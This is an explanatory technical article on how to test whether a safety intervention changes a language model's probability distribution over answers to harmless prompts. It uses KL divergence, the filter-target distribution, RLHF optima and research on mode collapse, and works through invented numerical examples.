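# How to test whether a safety intervention changes a language model's answers to harmless prompts

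## The claim being tested and the terms it uses

Large language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Safety interventions are changes developers make to reduce harmful output. A developer might retrain the model to refuse dangerous requests, alter its internal activations while it runs (steering), or add a second program, called an output classifier, that blocks harmful answers before they reach the user.

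Developers who announce such changes often say that the model behaves as before on everything else. "Everything else" means harmless prompts, the requests that the developer did not want the intervention to affect, such as requests for a recipe, help with a broken spreadsheet formula, or ideas for a birthday party. Whether the claim is true is a question about probabilities, but much of the evidence that developers offer for it is about an easier question.

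### Answers as a probability distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 entries. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the prompt and the answer so far. Multiplying these along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

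For any prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over all the answers it could give, including gibberish. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, warns against describing this as predicting the best next word, because the model supplies the distribution and picking from it is a separate decision. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, represents the distribution as a tree whose branches are possible next tokens. Some branches lead to refusals and others to helpful answers, and a study that examines only the most likely path, or a few samples, covers very little of the tree.

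The software usually picks each token at random. In plain sampling, it draws each token with the probability the model assigns, so two runs of the same prompt can produce different answers. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Temperature, written T, controls how random the sampling is. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Two tokens at 80% and 20% become 94% and 6% at T = 0.5, and 67% and 33% at T = 2. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and as T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Many systems also discard the least likely tokens, for example by keeping only the smallest set whose probabilities total at least 95%.

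These settings can hide a change or create the appearance of one. If an intervention shifts the probabilities of two possible openings from 80/20 to 55/45, greedy decoding returns the same opening before and after. Two copies of one model will look different if an evaluator samples them at different temperatures. Only sampling at T = 1, without cutting off unlikely tokens, draws from the model's own distribution, and Aboulalaâ recommends it to anyone who wants to study that distribution. A comparison should at least use the same settings for every model. For example, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled all their Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI at T = 0.6, although the recommended setting for one of them was 1.0.

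### KL divergence and its two directions

The usual measure of how far two distributions differ is KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler. For two distributions P and Q over the answers y to one prompt,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all answers. In words: draw an answer from P, work out how many times likelier it is under P than under Q, take the logarithm, and average over many draws. The result is never negative, and it is zero only if P and Q give every answer the same probability. "Nothing has changed on this prompt" and "the KL divergence is zero" are therefore the same statement.

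The order of P and Q matters. Suppose the prompt is "Name a hot drink" and the original model answers "tea" half the time and "coffee" half the time. After a change, it answers "tea" 99% of the time and "coffee" 1%. With natural logarithms, KL(changed‖original) is 0.64 and KL(original‖changed) is 1.61. If the changed model never answers "coffee", the first figure rises only to 0.69, its maximum here, while the second becomes infinite. This happens because KL(P‖Q) averages over answers drawn from P. Draws from the changed model never include "coffee", but half the draws from the original do, and the changed model gives that answer zero probability.

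An evaluator who wants to know whether a model has lost answers should therefore look at KL(original‖changed). Training methods mostly penalise the reverse, KL(changed‖original). Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this reverse divergence grows large when the changed model puts substantial probability on answers that the original would hardly ever give. Penalising it is a sensible way to discourage nonsense, but it only weakly discourages the model from narrowing its range of answers.

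Pinsker's inequality implies that no answer's probability can have changed by more than √(KL/2), so a KL of 0.02 rules out a shift of more than ten percentage points in any answer. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, uses the inequality to bound how far a model can neglect any one kind of output, and it holds equally for text. The KL between whole answers is the sum of the KLs at each token, each averaged over the texts that lead up to that token. A KL of 0.01 per token therefore adds up to 3 over an answer of 300 tokens, and at 3 the inequality rules out nothing. To interpret a published KL, a reader needs to know whether it is per token or per answer.

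### How training moves the probabilities

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. This produces a base model, which continues documents more readily than it answers questions. Lambert gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies the name, then continues with governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. All training after pretraining is called post-training. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through post-training, answers the same prompt in two sentences.

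Its first stage is normally supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token prediction on example conversations. This raises the probability of answers like the examples and, because probabilities sum to one, lowers the combined probability of all other answers.

Next come methods that learn from comparisons. People (or, these days, often another model) look at two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, such that the chance of answer 1 beating answer 2 is e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂). They then adjust the language model to earn a high average score, minus a penalty for drifting from a frozen reference model:

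average reward − β · KL(new‖reference).

The number β sets the price of drift. Lambert derives the exact distribution that this objective favours, and it is worth having in view, because much of what follows turns on it:

P_new(answer) ∝ P_reference(answer) × e^(r/β).

Suppose a harmless prompt has two acceptable answers that are equally likely under the reference model, and the reward model scores one of them a point higher. With β = 0.5, RLHF at its theoretical optimum makes the higher-scoring answer about 7.4 times as likely as the other (88% against 12%), even though neither answer is harmful. This shift of probability towards answers that already scored well, or were already likely, is called sharpening. RLHF at its theoretical optimum avoids it only where the reward model gives all acceptable answers the same score.

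Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't use a reward model. It trains on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against a reference model. In theory, it has the same objective as RLHF. In practice, the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, and Lambert describes how the probabilities of both can fall, with the rejected one falling further. The lost probability moves to other answers, perhaps ones that aren't in the training data. Lambert says it is not well known how much this matters.

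Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the model, scores them with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. This leaves the model's weights unchanged but changes the distribution of answers users see. For example, if the top-scoring answer has a 30% chance of appearing in a single draw, best-of-4 returns it 76% of the time. An output classifier that blocks an answer and requests another can also change the distribution, so unchanged weights are no evidence that the answers are unchanged.

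### The claim, and three things that can pass for it

The claim is that, for every harmless prompt, each possible answer has the same probability after the intervention as before it, so the KL divergence is zero. No finite test can establish this for every prompt, and a retrained model will almost never reach exactly zero, so a usable version of the claim has to name a set of prompts and a tolerance. If a harmless prompt has a few unacceptable answers, even an ideal intervention must change the distribution. The intervention should then be judged against the filter target, which is the reference distribution with those answers removed and the rest rescaled to sum to one. *ThinkSafe* (2026) proves that this is the closest acceptable distribution in KL.

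Some developers do aim for the strict version. The training method in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) includes a KL term that penalizes divergence on benign prompts from the already-aligned model from before the new safety training. This makes closeness a training goal, but how close the trained model ends up has to be measured separately.

Developers often report a weaker claim, and an invented example shows how much can go unnoticed. The prompt is "Suggest one event to raise money for our village sports club." The two columns show the model's answers before and after the developer trained it to be more careful about gambling and alcohol.

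| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raffle | 30% | 14% |
| Wine tasting | 25% | 10% |
| Quiz night | 20% | 20% |
| Sponsored walk | 14% | 25% |
| Bake sale | 10% | 30% |
| Refusal | 1% | 1% |

About 31 percentage points of probability have moved from some acceptable answers to others. The KL divergence is about 0.27 in either direction. The model is now less than half as likely to mention a wine tasting to a club that asks.

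The two models could have identical accuracy on benchmarks. Benchmarks mostly pose questions with a right answer, and this prompt has none. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, distinguishes tasks where variation is an error, such as naming the capital of France, from tasks where it is the goal, such as generating ideas. A score on the first kind of task tells us little about the second. Even on questions with right answers, a score can stay the same while the distribution of answers changes. Karouzos and colleagues found that every Olmo 3 model they tried on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, solved 94 to 97% of them at least once in 16 attempts. On a single attempt, the base model solved 56% and one of its fully post-trained descendants solved 93%.

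Refusals are also as rare as they were before the intervention. The over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, covers one row of the table. Evaluators usually measure it on prompts chosen to look dangerous. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) counts refusals on the XSTest benchmark's 250 safe prompts, which resemble unsafe ones, and *Safety for Whom?* (2026) pairs harmless questions about an event or institution with harmful requests about the same thing. A low rate on such prompts is a good sign about refusals, but it doesn't show what the model answers when it does not refuse.

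A diversity score describes one model at a time, and two models can be equally varied while giving different answers. The table has the same six percentages in both columns, attached to different rows, so any score computed from the spread of the probabilities is exactly equal for both. Scores that compare the wording or meaning of sampled answers would not be exactly equal, but they need not fall, since the answers still include five different ideas. Diversity scores can also disagree with one another. When Karouzos and colleagues had the models write stories, the wording grew more varied after post-training (0.23 to 0.80 on a measure of distinct word sequences) while the meanings became more similar (0.54 to 0.20 on a measure of distance between them), so reporting only the first result would have been badly misleading.

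### Which model to compare with

The test needs a reference model to represent the model before the intervention, and the choice of reference can change the conclusion. Some developers publish the base model, but comparing against it measures the effect of all post-training, including changes that everybody wanted, such as no longer adding calendar trivia to an answer about 2006.

The Olmo 3 results show how misleading this can be. Karouzos and colleagues followed two lines of models, Think (trained to reason at length before answering) and Instruct (trained to answer directly), and reported the variety of meaning lost at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

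| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Anyone who compared the finished Think model with the base model and blamed the last stage would charge it with a loss of 62 points, when that stage in fact gave 4 points back. The Instruct line is odder still. Its supervised fine-tuning started from the Think model that had just been through the same stage, and not from the base model. Against the base model the stage shows a loss of 38 points. Against the model it actually started from, it shows a gain, from 38% of the base model's variety to 62%. Both figures are correct, and only the second is about what that training did. (Karouzos and colleagues were studying post-training in general, and none of these stages isolates safety training.)

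You can't find the KL divergence between the previous and final models by measuring each one's divergence from the base model and subtracting. A safety step can even bring a model closer to the base model while changing most of its answers. The base model also usually needs its prompts in a different format, so some of the measured difference may come from the prompt. For example, *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* uses a bare layout with the labels "User" and "Assistant" for the base model, and the special formatting from training for its fine-tuned versions.

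A comparison measures the effect of a safety intervention only if the reference is the model from just before that intervention. For steering or an output classifier, the developer can easily get this reference by switching the intervention off. For a separate round of safety training, the reference is the checkpoint from which that round began. Lambert notes that the KL penalty in RLHF is most often measured from the instruction-tuned model and sometimes from an earlier checkpoint of the reinforcement learning, so a KL figure in a training log usually measures change over only one stage of training.

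Developers often mix safety examples into a larger training run, along with coding, mathematics and general chat, so there is no checkpoint from just before the safety training. The nearest substitute is an otherwise identical run without the safety examples, which costs as much as the original. Outside researchers can seldom do this. They can work with a family like Olmo 3, whose makers have released the checkpoints and data from every stage, but for a closed model they depend on the developer to run the comparison.

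## What removing only the harmful answers would do to the probabilities

To get the filter target for a prompt, delete the unacceptable answers from the reference distribution and scale up the rest by one common factor:

p*(y|x) = p(y|x) · s(x,y) / Z(x).

Here p is the reference model, x is the prompt and y is an answer. The function s equals 1 for acceptable answers and 0 for the rest. Z(x) is the acceptance rate, the probability that an answer to x sampled from the reference model is acceptable. For most harmless prompts, Z(x) is very close to 1.

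With a reliable checker, you can sample from this distribution without any training. You draw an answer from the reference model, discard it if it fails the check, and repeat until one passes, which takes 1/Z draws on average. An output classifier that works this way and makes no mistakes implements the filter target exactly. If the classifier instead replaces each blocked answer with a refusal, the result is slightly different, because every other acceptable answer keeps its original probability and the refusal gains the total probability of the blocked answers.

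### The smallest change that does the job

Let q be any distribution that gives probability only to acceptable answers. On those answers p* is just p divided by Z, so

log(q/p) = log(q/p*) + log(p*/p) = log(q/p*) − log Z.

Averaging over answers drawn from q turns the log-ratios into divergences:

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p*) − log Z.

The last term is the same for every q. The term before it is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p*. So of all distributions with no unacceptable answers, the filter target is the single closest to the reference model, and its divergence is KL(p*‖p) = −log Z. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses the same distribution to train models that prove theorems, with a proof checker as s.

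The identity splits the divergence of any fully safe model into two parts. The first, −log Z, is the unavoidable result of removing the harmful answers. The second, KL(q‖p*), is the excess divergence, which measures how much the intervention changed the relative probabilities of the harmless answers.

The unavoidable part of the divergence depends on how many of the reference answers to a prompt are harmful. It is 0.001 if one in a thousand is harmful, 0.69 if half are, and 3.9 if 98% are. A divergence of 3.9 on a request for a nerve agent recipe may therefore contain no excess, while 0.1 on a request for a soup recipe is probably nearly all excess. An average over harmless and harmful prompts together is almost impossible to interpret.

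For example, a prompt might have five possible answers, A to E, of which only E is harmful. One intervention applies only the filter. The other also squares the resulting probabilities and rescales them, as sampling whole answers at a temperature of 0.5 would do.

| Answer | Reference | Filtered | Log-ratio | Filtered and squared | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.421 | 0.05 | 0.587 | 0.38 |
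| B | 0.25 | 0.263 | 0.05 | 0.229 | −0.09 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.211 | 0.05 | 0.147 | −0.31 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.05 | 0.037 | −1.00 |
| E (harmful) | 0.05 | 0 | −∞ | 0 | −∞ |

Both interventions remove E completely, so a safety benchmark would give them the same score. The filtered model has a divergence of −log 0.95 = 0.051, with no excess. The squared model has a divergence of 0.123, of which 0.072 is excess, so more than half of its divergence was not needed to remove E.

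### The flat log-ratio test

The log-ratio columns can be used to test whether the changed model keeps acceptable answers in their old proportions. An answer's log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the changed model to its probability under the reference model. A pure filter gives every acceptable answer the same log-ratio, so a plot of the acceptable answers is a flat line. Conversely, if the line is flat across all acceptable answers, their proportions are exactly unchanged.

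You don't need to know Z to run the test, and the changed model doesn't have to be perfectly safe. If it still gave E one time in a hundred, the line would be at a different height but still flat.

A change in the ratio between two acceptable answers is enough to show that the safety training did more than remove harmful ones. In the invented village sports club example, quiz nights were twice as likely as bake sales before the training and two-thirds as likely after it, a threefold change. Both are acceptable by anyone's definition, so this result would hold even if the developer argued that raffles and wine tastings had become unacceptable because the training was about gambling and alcohol.

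An evaluator who samples only from the changed model will mostly see answers whose probability rose. D, for example, lost about 63% of its probability and has the lowest log-ratio of any safe answer in the table, but it makes up less than 4% of the squared model's output. Sampling from the reference model and discarding the harmful answers is much more likely to turn up answers whose probability fell.

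Removing only the harmful answers multiplies the probability of every harmless answer by the same factor, but it can change the probabilities of single tokens by different factors. Suppose a model starts its answer with either of two harmless words, each half the time, and 10% of the answers that begin with the second word turn out to be harmful. Removing those answers changes the split between the two opening words from 50/50 to about 53/47. Even a perfect filter can therefore cause small changes in next-token probabilities.

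There is a wrinkle about the direction of the divergence. KL(original‖changed) is the direction that reveals lost answers, but for a perfect filter it is infinite, because the original sometimes gives E and the filtered model never does. The fix is to put the filter target in the original's place. Write A for the set of acceptable answers, q(A) for the changed model's total probability on them, and q_A for those answers' probabilities rescaled to sum to one. Then

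KL(p*‖q) = −log q(A) + KL(p*‖q_A),

which Kruszewski and colleagues obtain as a special case of a more general decomposition. The first term measures the unacceptable answers that remain, and the second the distortion among the acceptable ones. For the squared model these are 0 and 0.083.

### What training with a KL penalty aims at

Most developers who want a safer model retrain it, usually with the RLHF objective, whose optimum is proportional to p·e^(r/β). The derivation is short. Writing the reward and the penalty as averages over answers drawn from q and collecting terms,

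J(q) = E_q[r] − β·KL(q‖p) = −β · E_q[ log q − log(p·e^(r/β)) ].

The quantity p·e^(r/β) becomes a probability distribution, g, once divided by its sum, Z_β. So

J(q) = −β · KL(q‖g) + β · log Z_β,  with g = p·e^(r/β) / Z_β.

The second term doesn't depend on q. Maximising the objective is therefore the same as minimising the divergence from g, and a model that did it perfectly would equal g. How g treats two answers depends only on their reference probabilities and rewards, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, emphasise:

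g(y₁)/g(y₂) = p(y₁)/p(y₂) × e^((r₁ − r₂)/β).

If the reward is 1 for acceptable answers and 0 for unacceptable ones, the exponential factor is the same for every acceptable answer, so they keep their old proportions whatever the value of β. The penalty strength β affects only how much probability the harmful answer keeps. In the five-answer example, E falls from 5% to 1.9% at β = 1, to 0.7% at β = 0.5 and to about two in a million at β = 0.1. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that g approaches the filter target as β shrinks towards zero. In theory, then, safety training with a yes/no reward does what developers say it does, with a flat log-ratio and no excess among the acceptable answers.

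A graded reward also changes the ratios between acceptable answers. Suppose the reward is a safety score between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's estimate of the chance that an answer is safe, and β is 0.05. A gap of 0.1 between two acceptable answers then multiplies their ratio by about 7.4, as a gap of 1 did at β = 0.5. If B scores 1.0, A, C and D score 0.9 each, and E scores 0, then B, which was the second most likely answer, rises from 25% to 73% at the optimum. The excess divergence is 0.46, about nine times the divergence that removing E requires. GX-Chen and colleagues do the same calculation at β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, and get a factor of around 10⁴³.

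A developer can avoid this by thresholding the score before training, so that every answer above the threshold gets the same reward. Two answers with nearly equal scores then get opposite treatment if they fall on either side of the threshold. This drawback seems acceptable if the developer wants to claim unchanged behaviour. Thresholding is harder to apply to reward models that blend safety with helpfulness, because the developer usually wants more helpful answers to get higher rewards. That goal is legitimate, but it differs from leaving harmless answers unchanged.

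Reversing the direction of the KL penalty doesn't solve the problem with a graded reward either. Some researchers choose a penalty of β·KL(p‖q) in the hope of preserving more answers. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its optimum is g(y) = β·p(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. With the same scores and the same β, B ends up with 70% instead of 73%, and about 0.25% of E's original probability remains.

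Some changes that make a model's answers more varied also fail the flat test. One common addition to the objective is an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading its probability widely. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a bonus of strength η raises the reference probabilities in the target to the power β/(β+η). With a yes/no reward and η equal to β, A goes from four times as likely as D to twice as likely. Their remedy for narrowing, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), raises the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely gives, so that all the good answers become equally likely. In the five-answer example, each good answer gets 25%, and the excess divergence is about 0.12, compared with 0.072 from squaring. MARA may well suit a brainstorming tool, but a developer who used it could not also say that harmless answers stayed as they were.

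### Where the narrowing comes from

Models trained with a yes/no reward often lose variety in their answers, which shouldn't happen if the reward leaves the acceptable answers in the same proportions to one another. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and formal proof, where a program marks each answer right or wrong. A yes/no safety check has the same structure, so the cause of the loss matters for safety training too.

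Kruszewski and colleagues blame the choice of divergence, and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also point to it. The objective equals −β·KL(q‖g) plus a constant, so training minimises a KL averaged over the model's own answers. This is the reverse KL relative to the target. Researchers call it mode-seeking because it barely penalises the model for dropping answers, as with the tea and coffee. They call the forward KL, KL(g‖q), mass-covering.

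Kruszewski and colleagues illustrate the difference with three possible answers, the second of which a checker rejects. The starting model gives the three answers almost equal probabilities, so the filter target is 50%, 0% and 50%. The last two columns show the result of the decomposition above.

| Model | Probabilities | KL(p*‖q) | From rejected answers | From distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 |
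| Lopsided | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Nearly one answer | 0.01, 0.10, 0.89 | 1.67 | 0.11 | 1.56 |

The reverse KL from the filter target is infinite for all three models, because each still sometimes gives the rejected answer. For a divergence very close to the reverse KL, the scores are 34.1 for the untouched model, 10.3 for the lopsided one and 10.6 for the one that has nearly stopped giving one of the acceptable answers. These scores depend almost entirely on the share of rejected answers and barely reflect the distortion among acceptable ones.

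The forward KL has the opposite weakness. It scores the untouched model as better, even though that model gives the rejected answer a third of the time. Kruszewski and colleagues concede that weaker adherence to the constraint is harmless in theorem proving but could be more worrying when the constraint is about behaviour.

Kruszewski and colleagues show that developers can minimise the forward KL to the filter target with ordinary tools, by sampling from the reference model, discarding the failures and fine-tuning on the rest. The model can overfit a finite pool of samples, and the method discards many samples when Z is small.

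GX-Chen and colleagues reject the explanation from divergences, and their argument seems mathematically sound. If the model can represent the target exactly, the forward and reverse KL are both zero at the target, and minimising either leads there. They give different results in textbook examples because the model is too simple to match the target. When a single bell curve is fitted to a target with two peaks, minimising the reverse KL places the curve on one peak, while minimising the forward KL spreads it over both. A model with a separate adjustable probability for every outcome would reach the two-peaked target with either KL.

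The divergence can therefore cause narrowing only if the network can't represent the filtered distribution or training stops short of the optimum. Kruszewski and colleagues partly accept this, since they attribute the loss to approximation "within a restricted parametric family". They propose distinguishing the two possibilities by moving gradually from forward towards reverse KL during training, but leave the experiment for future work.

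GX-Chen and colleagues blame the target instead. The 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* attributes the collapse to the objective "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used", for two reasons. The first is the exponential effect of reward gaps. This reason holds, because with graded rewards and a small β the target is narrow and a better optimiser would not help. The second is that equal rewards never raise the probability of a rare good answer relative to a common one. That is a defect under their definition of a diverse target, in which every high-reward answer has high probability, but a claim of unchanged behaviour requires keeping the reference proportions. So for yes/no rewards, the two groups agree about what the target is but disagree about whether it is desirable.

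This literature often uses the word "collapse" unhelpfully. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same target and concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because every answer keeps a probability above zero. But an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ also meets that condition, and the model would practically never give it.

 A probability of 10⁻⁴³ is above zero too.

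With yes/no rewards, the target can't cause the sharpening, so experiments that use them can help separate the explanations. GX-Chen and colleagues first trained a list of 100 probabilities, with no language model, for 3,000 steps. The probabilities all started equal, but the reference distribution made one of two equally rewarded answers 15 times as likely as the other. After training, the list had the same 15-to-1 ratio between those two answers, as the formula predicts.

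They then trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B to output a random number, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either and 0 for anything else. Across several β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving a single number every time. In most runs that number was 1, which the starting model already favoured.

If the starting model favoured 1 strongly enough, the target was close to "always 1", and runs that settled on 1 did roughly what the objective specifies. That can't explain any run that settled on 2, because the target never makes 2 more likely than 1 when the rewards are equal. But many MARA runs kept both numbers at near-equal rates with the same algorithm and similar values of β, so changing the target clearly had an effect. The evidence seems to support both causes.

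*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model's answers can become less varied even without a narrow target or a weak network. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), the model trains on answers it has just generated, using yes/no rewards from an automatic checker. A correct answer that is already likely turns up more often, so it is reinforced more often and becomes even more likely. This continues after the model has stopped getting better at the task.

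Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on school competition problems for 20 passes through the data, with eight attempts per problem. Accuracy on held-out problems levelled off at about 72% after the fifth pass. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, the chance of solving a problem from two harder benchmarks in one attempt rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The extra training barely improved accuracy, and the model lost some of its rarer routes to a solution.

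The small penalty helps to explain why nothing stops this. During training, an answer's effective reward is r − β·log(q/p). At β = 0.001, an answer that is ten times as likely as it was under the reference model loses only 0.0023 from a reward of 1, so the pull back towards the reference proportions is tiny compared with the noise from a handful of samples.

At β = 0 there is no KL penalty, so every distribution over acceptable answers scores the same, and the objective doesn't distinguish the filter target from a model with one answer left. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly criticises maximising average reward, and describes a KL penalty as merely opposing the pressure to collapse. That description fits graded rewards, but with yes/no rewards the average reward and the KL penalty don't conflict over how probability is divided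 among acceptable answers.

Many of the results that Kruszewski and colleagues attribute to the reverse KL come from runs without a penalty. Most of the reinforcement-learning runs in their theorem-proving experiments used no penalty (β = 0). The run with β = 0.1 also minimised a reverse KL, but it kept most of the starting model's variety. This suggests that the missing penalty explains the loss of variety in the other runs at least as much as the direction of the divergence does.

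Graded rewards are the most favorable case for the target explanation, and even there the evidence is moderate. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts with a reward model. Ordinary training lowered the score for variety of meaning from 0.220 to 0.192. The average number of distinct answers per prompt fell from 4.01 to 3.88, which is within the margin of error. The theory's optimum at a small β would be far narrower than this, so training presumably stopped long before reaching it. MARA with a forward-KL penalty raised the number of distinct answers to 4.62, but the score for variety of meaning was still only 0.193.

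An evaluator with access to the rewards can tell the causes apart using the same log-ratios as the flat test. If the target is responsible, each answer's log-ratio should rise linearly with its reward, with slope 1/β, and answers with equal rewards should have equal log-ratios however common they were. If self-reinforcement is responsible, equally rewarded answers should have different log-ratios, usually higher for those that were already common. The squared model in the five-answer example is a pure case of self-reinforcement. Its log-ratios rise one for one with the logarithm of the reference probability, and no yes/no reward could have produced them at the optimum.

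## Comparing probabilities directly on harmless prompts

The log-ratios of single answers show the pattern of a change, and their average, the KL divergence, gives its size. There are infinitely many possible answers, so nobody can compute that average exactly for two large language models. An evaluator who has the weights of both models can estimate it:

1. Choose a set of harmless prompts.
2. Sample several complete answers to each prompt from one of the models, at T = 1.
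3. Run each answer through both models and record the log-probability that each gives to every token.
4. Subtract one set of log-probabilities from the other and add up the differences along the answer. The total is the answer's log-ratio.
5. Average the log-ratios over the answers to each prompt, then over the prompts.

This estimate is right on average but often very noisy, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) explain in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. In the invented village sports club example, the true KL(original‖changed) is 0.27. A single draw from the original model contributes 0.76 if it is "raffle" and −1.10 if it is "bake sale", so an evaluator who draws one or two answers can easily get a negative estimate, even though KL divergence is never negative. The typical error is about 0.22 with ten draws, and reducing it to 0.02 takes roughly 1,000.

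Amini and colleagues improve on the simple method with little extra computation. At each step of a sampled answer, both models have already computed a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The evaluator can use all of these probabilities, instead of only those of the sampled token, to calculate the exact KL divergence for that step, and then add up the steps. Amini and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate is never noisier than the simple method's. When they compared GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning it to write positive film reviews, it gave the steadiest estimates of all the methods they tried.

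### Drawing answers from both models

Sampling only from the changed model tends to miss answers that became rarer, as the five-answer example showed, and sampling only from the original tends to miss answers that became more common. Suppose a safety intervention makes a model add "see a doctor first" to a fifth of its answers about stretching, up from one in a thousand, and changes nothing else. The KL is 0.88 with answers drawn from the changed model but 0.22 with answers drawn from the original, and a sample of 100 answers from the original would probably not include the warning.

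If the intervention instead cuts how often a suggestion appears, from a fifth of the answers to one in a thousand, the two figures swap. The evaluator therefore needs to sample answers from both models and filter the unacceptable ones out of the original model's sample. It also helps to sort the sampled answers by log-ratio and read those at both ends, because the evaluator can't tell from a single number that the change was a medical warning.

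Some researchers use a symmetric measure to avoid the choice. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, and it never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba that works on the Qwen models, uses it partly because KL can be undefined when the sampling software cuts off unlikely tokens. But the team computed it at each position of answers sampled only from the retrained model, so the comparison left out texts that only the original model would have written.

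### Small numbers per token

A divergence as small as 0.01 nats per token (nats are the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural) adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token answer. A typical answer is then about 150 times as likely under the model that wrote it as under the other one. Pinsker's inequality guarantees that no answer's probability has changed by more than ten percentage points only if the average divergence over those 500 tokens is at most 0.00004 nats per token.

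An average per token also doesn't show where in the answer the change is. An answer of 500 tokens with no change at 490 positions and 0.5 nats at each of the other ten also averages 0.01. If those ten positions decide which idea the answer proposes, the user gets a different answer. *Sparse but Critical* compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of token positions under one training recipe and more than 98% under another. Inserting a small share of the retrained model's tokens into the original's answers progressively recovered the gain in accuracy, and inserting a similarly small number of the original's tokens into the retrained model's answers brought its accuracy back down to the original level.

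A large total can also come from changes that few users would care about. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, compared an aligned Llama model with its base model on harmful requests and found that the tokens the aligned model made less likely were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. KL adds up changes in formatting, such as a switch from dashes to bullet points, together with changes in content, such as a switch from raffles to bake sales. A very low whole-answer KL is therefore strong evidence that nothing changed, but someone still has to find out what changed when it is high.

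The variety of a model's next tokens is also a poor guide to the variety of its answers. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony et al., 2024) was an early attempt to separate the two. It followed a series of models through a controlled training pipeline and found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affected token-level and output-level diversity differently.

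For example, a model might choose freely between five fundraising events in its opening line and then write a nearly fixed paragraph about whichever one it chose. Its tokens are almost certain on average, but its answers vary. Another model might always propose a raffle but describe it with different adjectives each time.

Later work has superseded the 2024 result on which training stage causes the damage. Karouzos and colleagues found that in the Olmo 3 models, the stage responsible depends on the training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev and Fithian, 2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model either less or more varied than the people it imitates, and that more data brings it closer to their level.

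### How a divergence comes out too low

The quickest check compares only the probabilities of the first token, since safety training may change the start of an answer most. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) compared aligned Llama and Gemma models with their base models and found that KL(aligned‖base) was much higher over the first few tokens than later. But they measured it on 330 harmful instructions, paired with harmful answers that another model had written, so their result doesn't show where the change falls on a harmless prompt. Because they compared against base models, it also doesn't show how much of the change came from safety training.

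Even when the divergence per token falls over the course of an answer, the later tokens can account for most of the total. For Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests, Bach and colleagues report a divergence of about 1.8 per token early in the answer and about 0.5 later. If the first five tokens had 1.8 each and the next 295 had 0.5 each, the opening would contribute 9 nats and the rest about 148. On a harmless prompt, the opening may hardly change. A first-token check would miss a switch from suggesting a raffle to suggesting a bake sale if both answers began "You could hold a", though it would catch a rise in answers that begin "I cannot".

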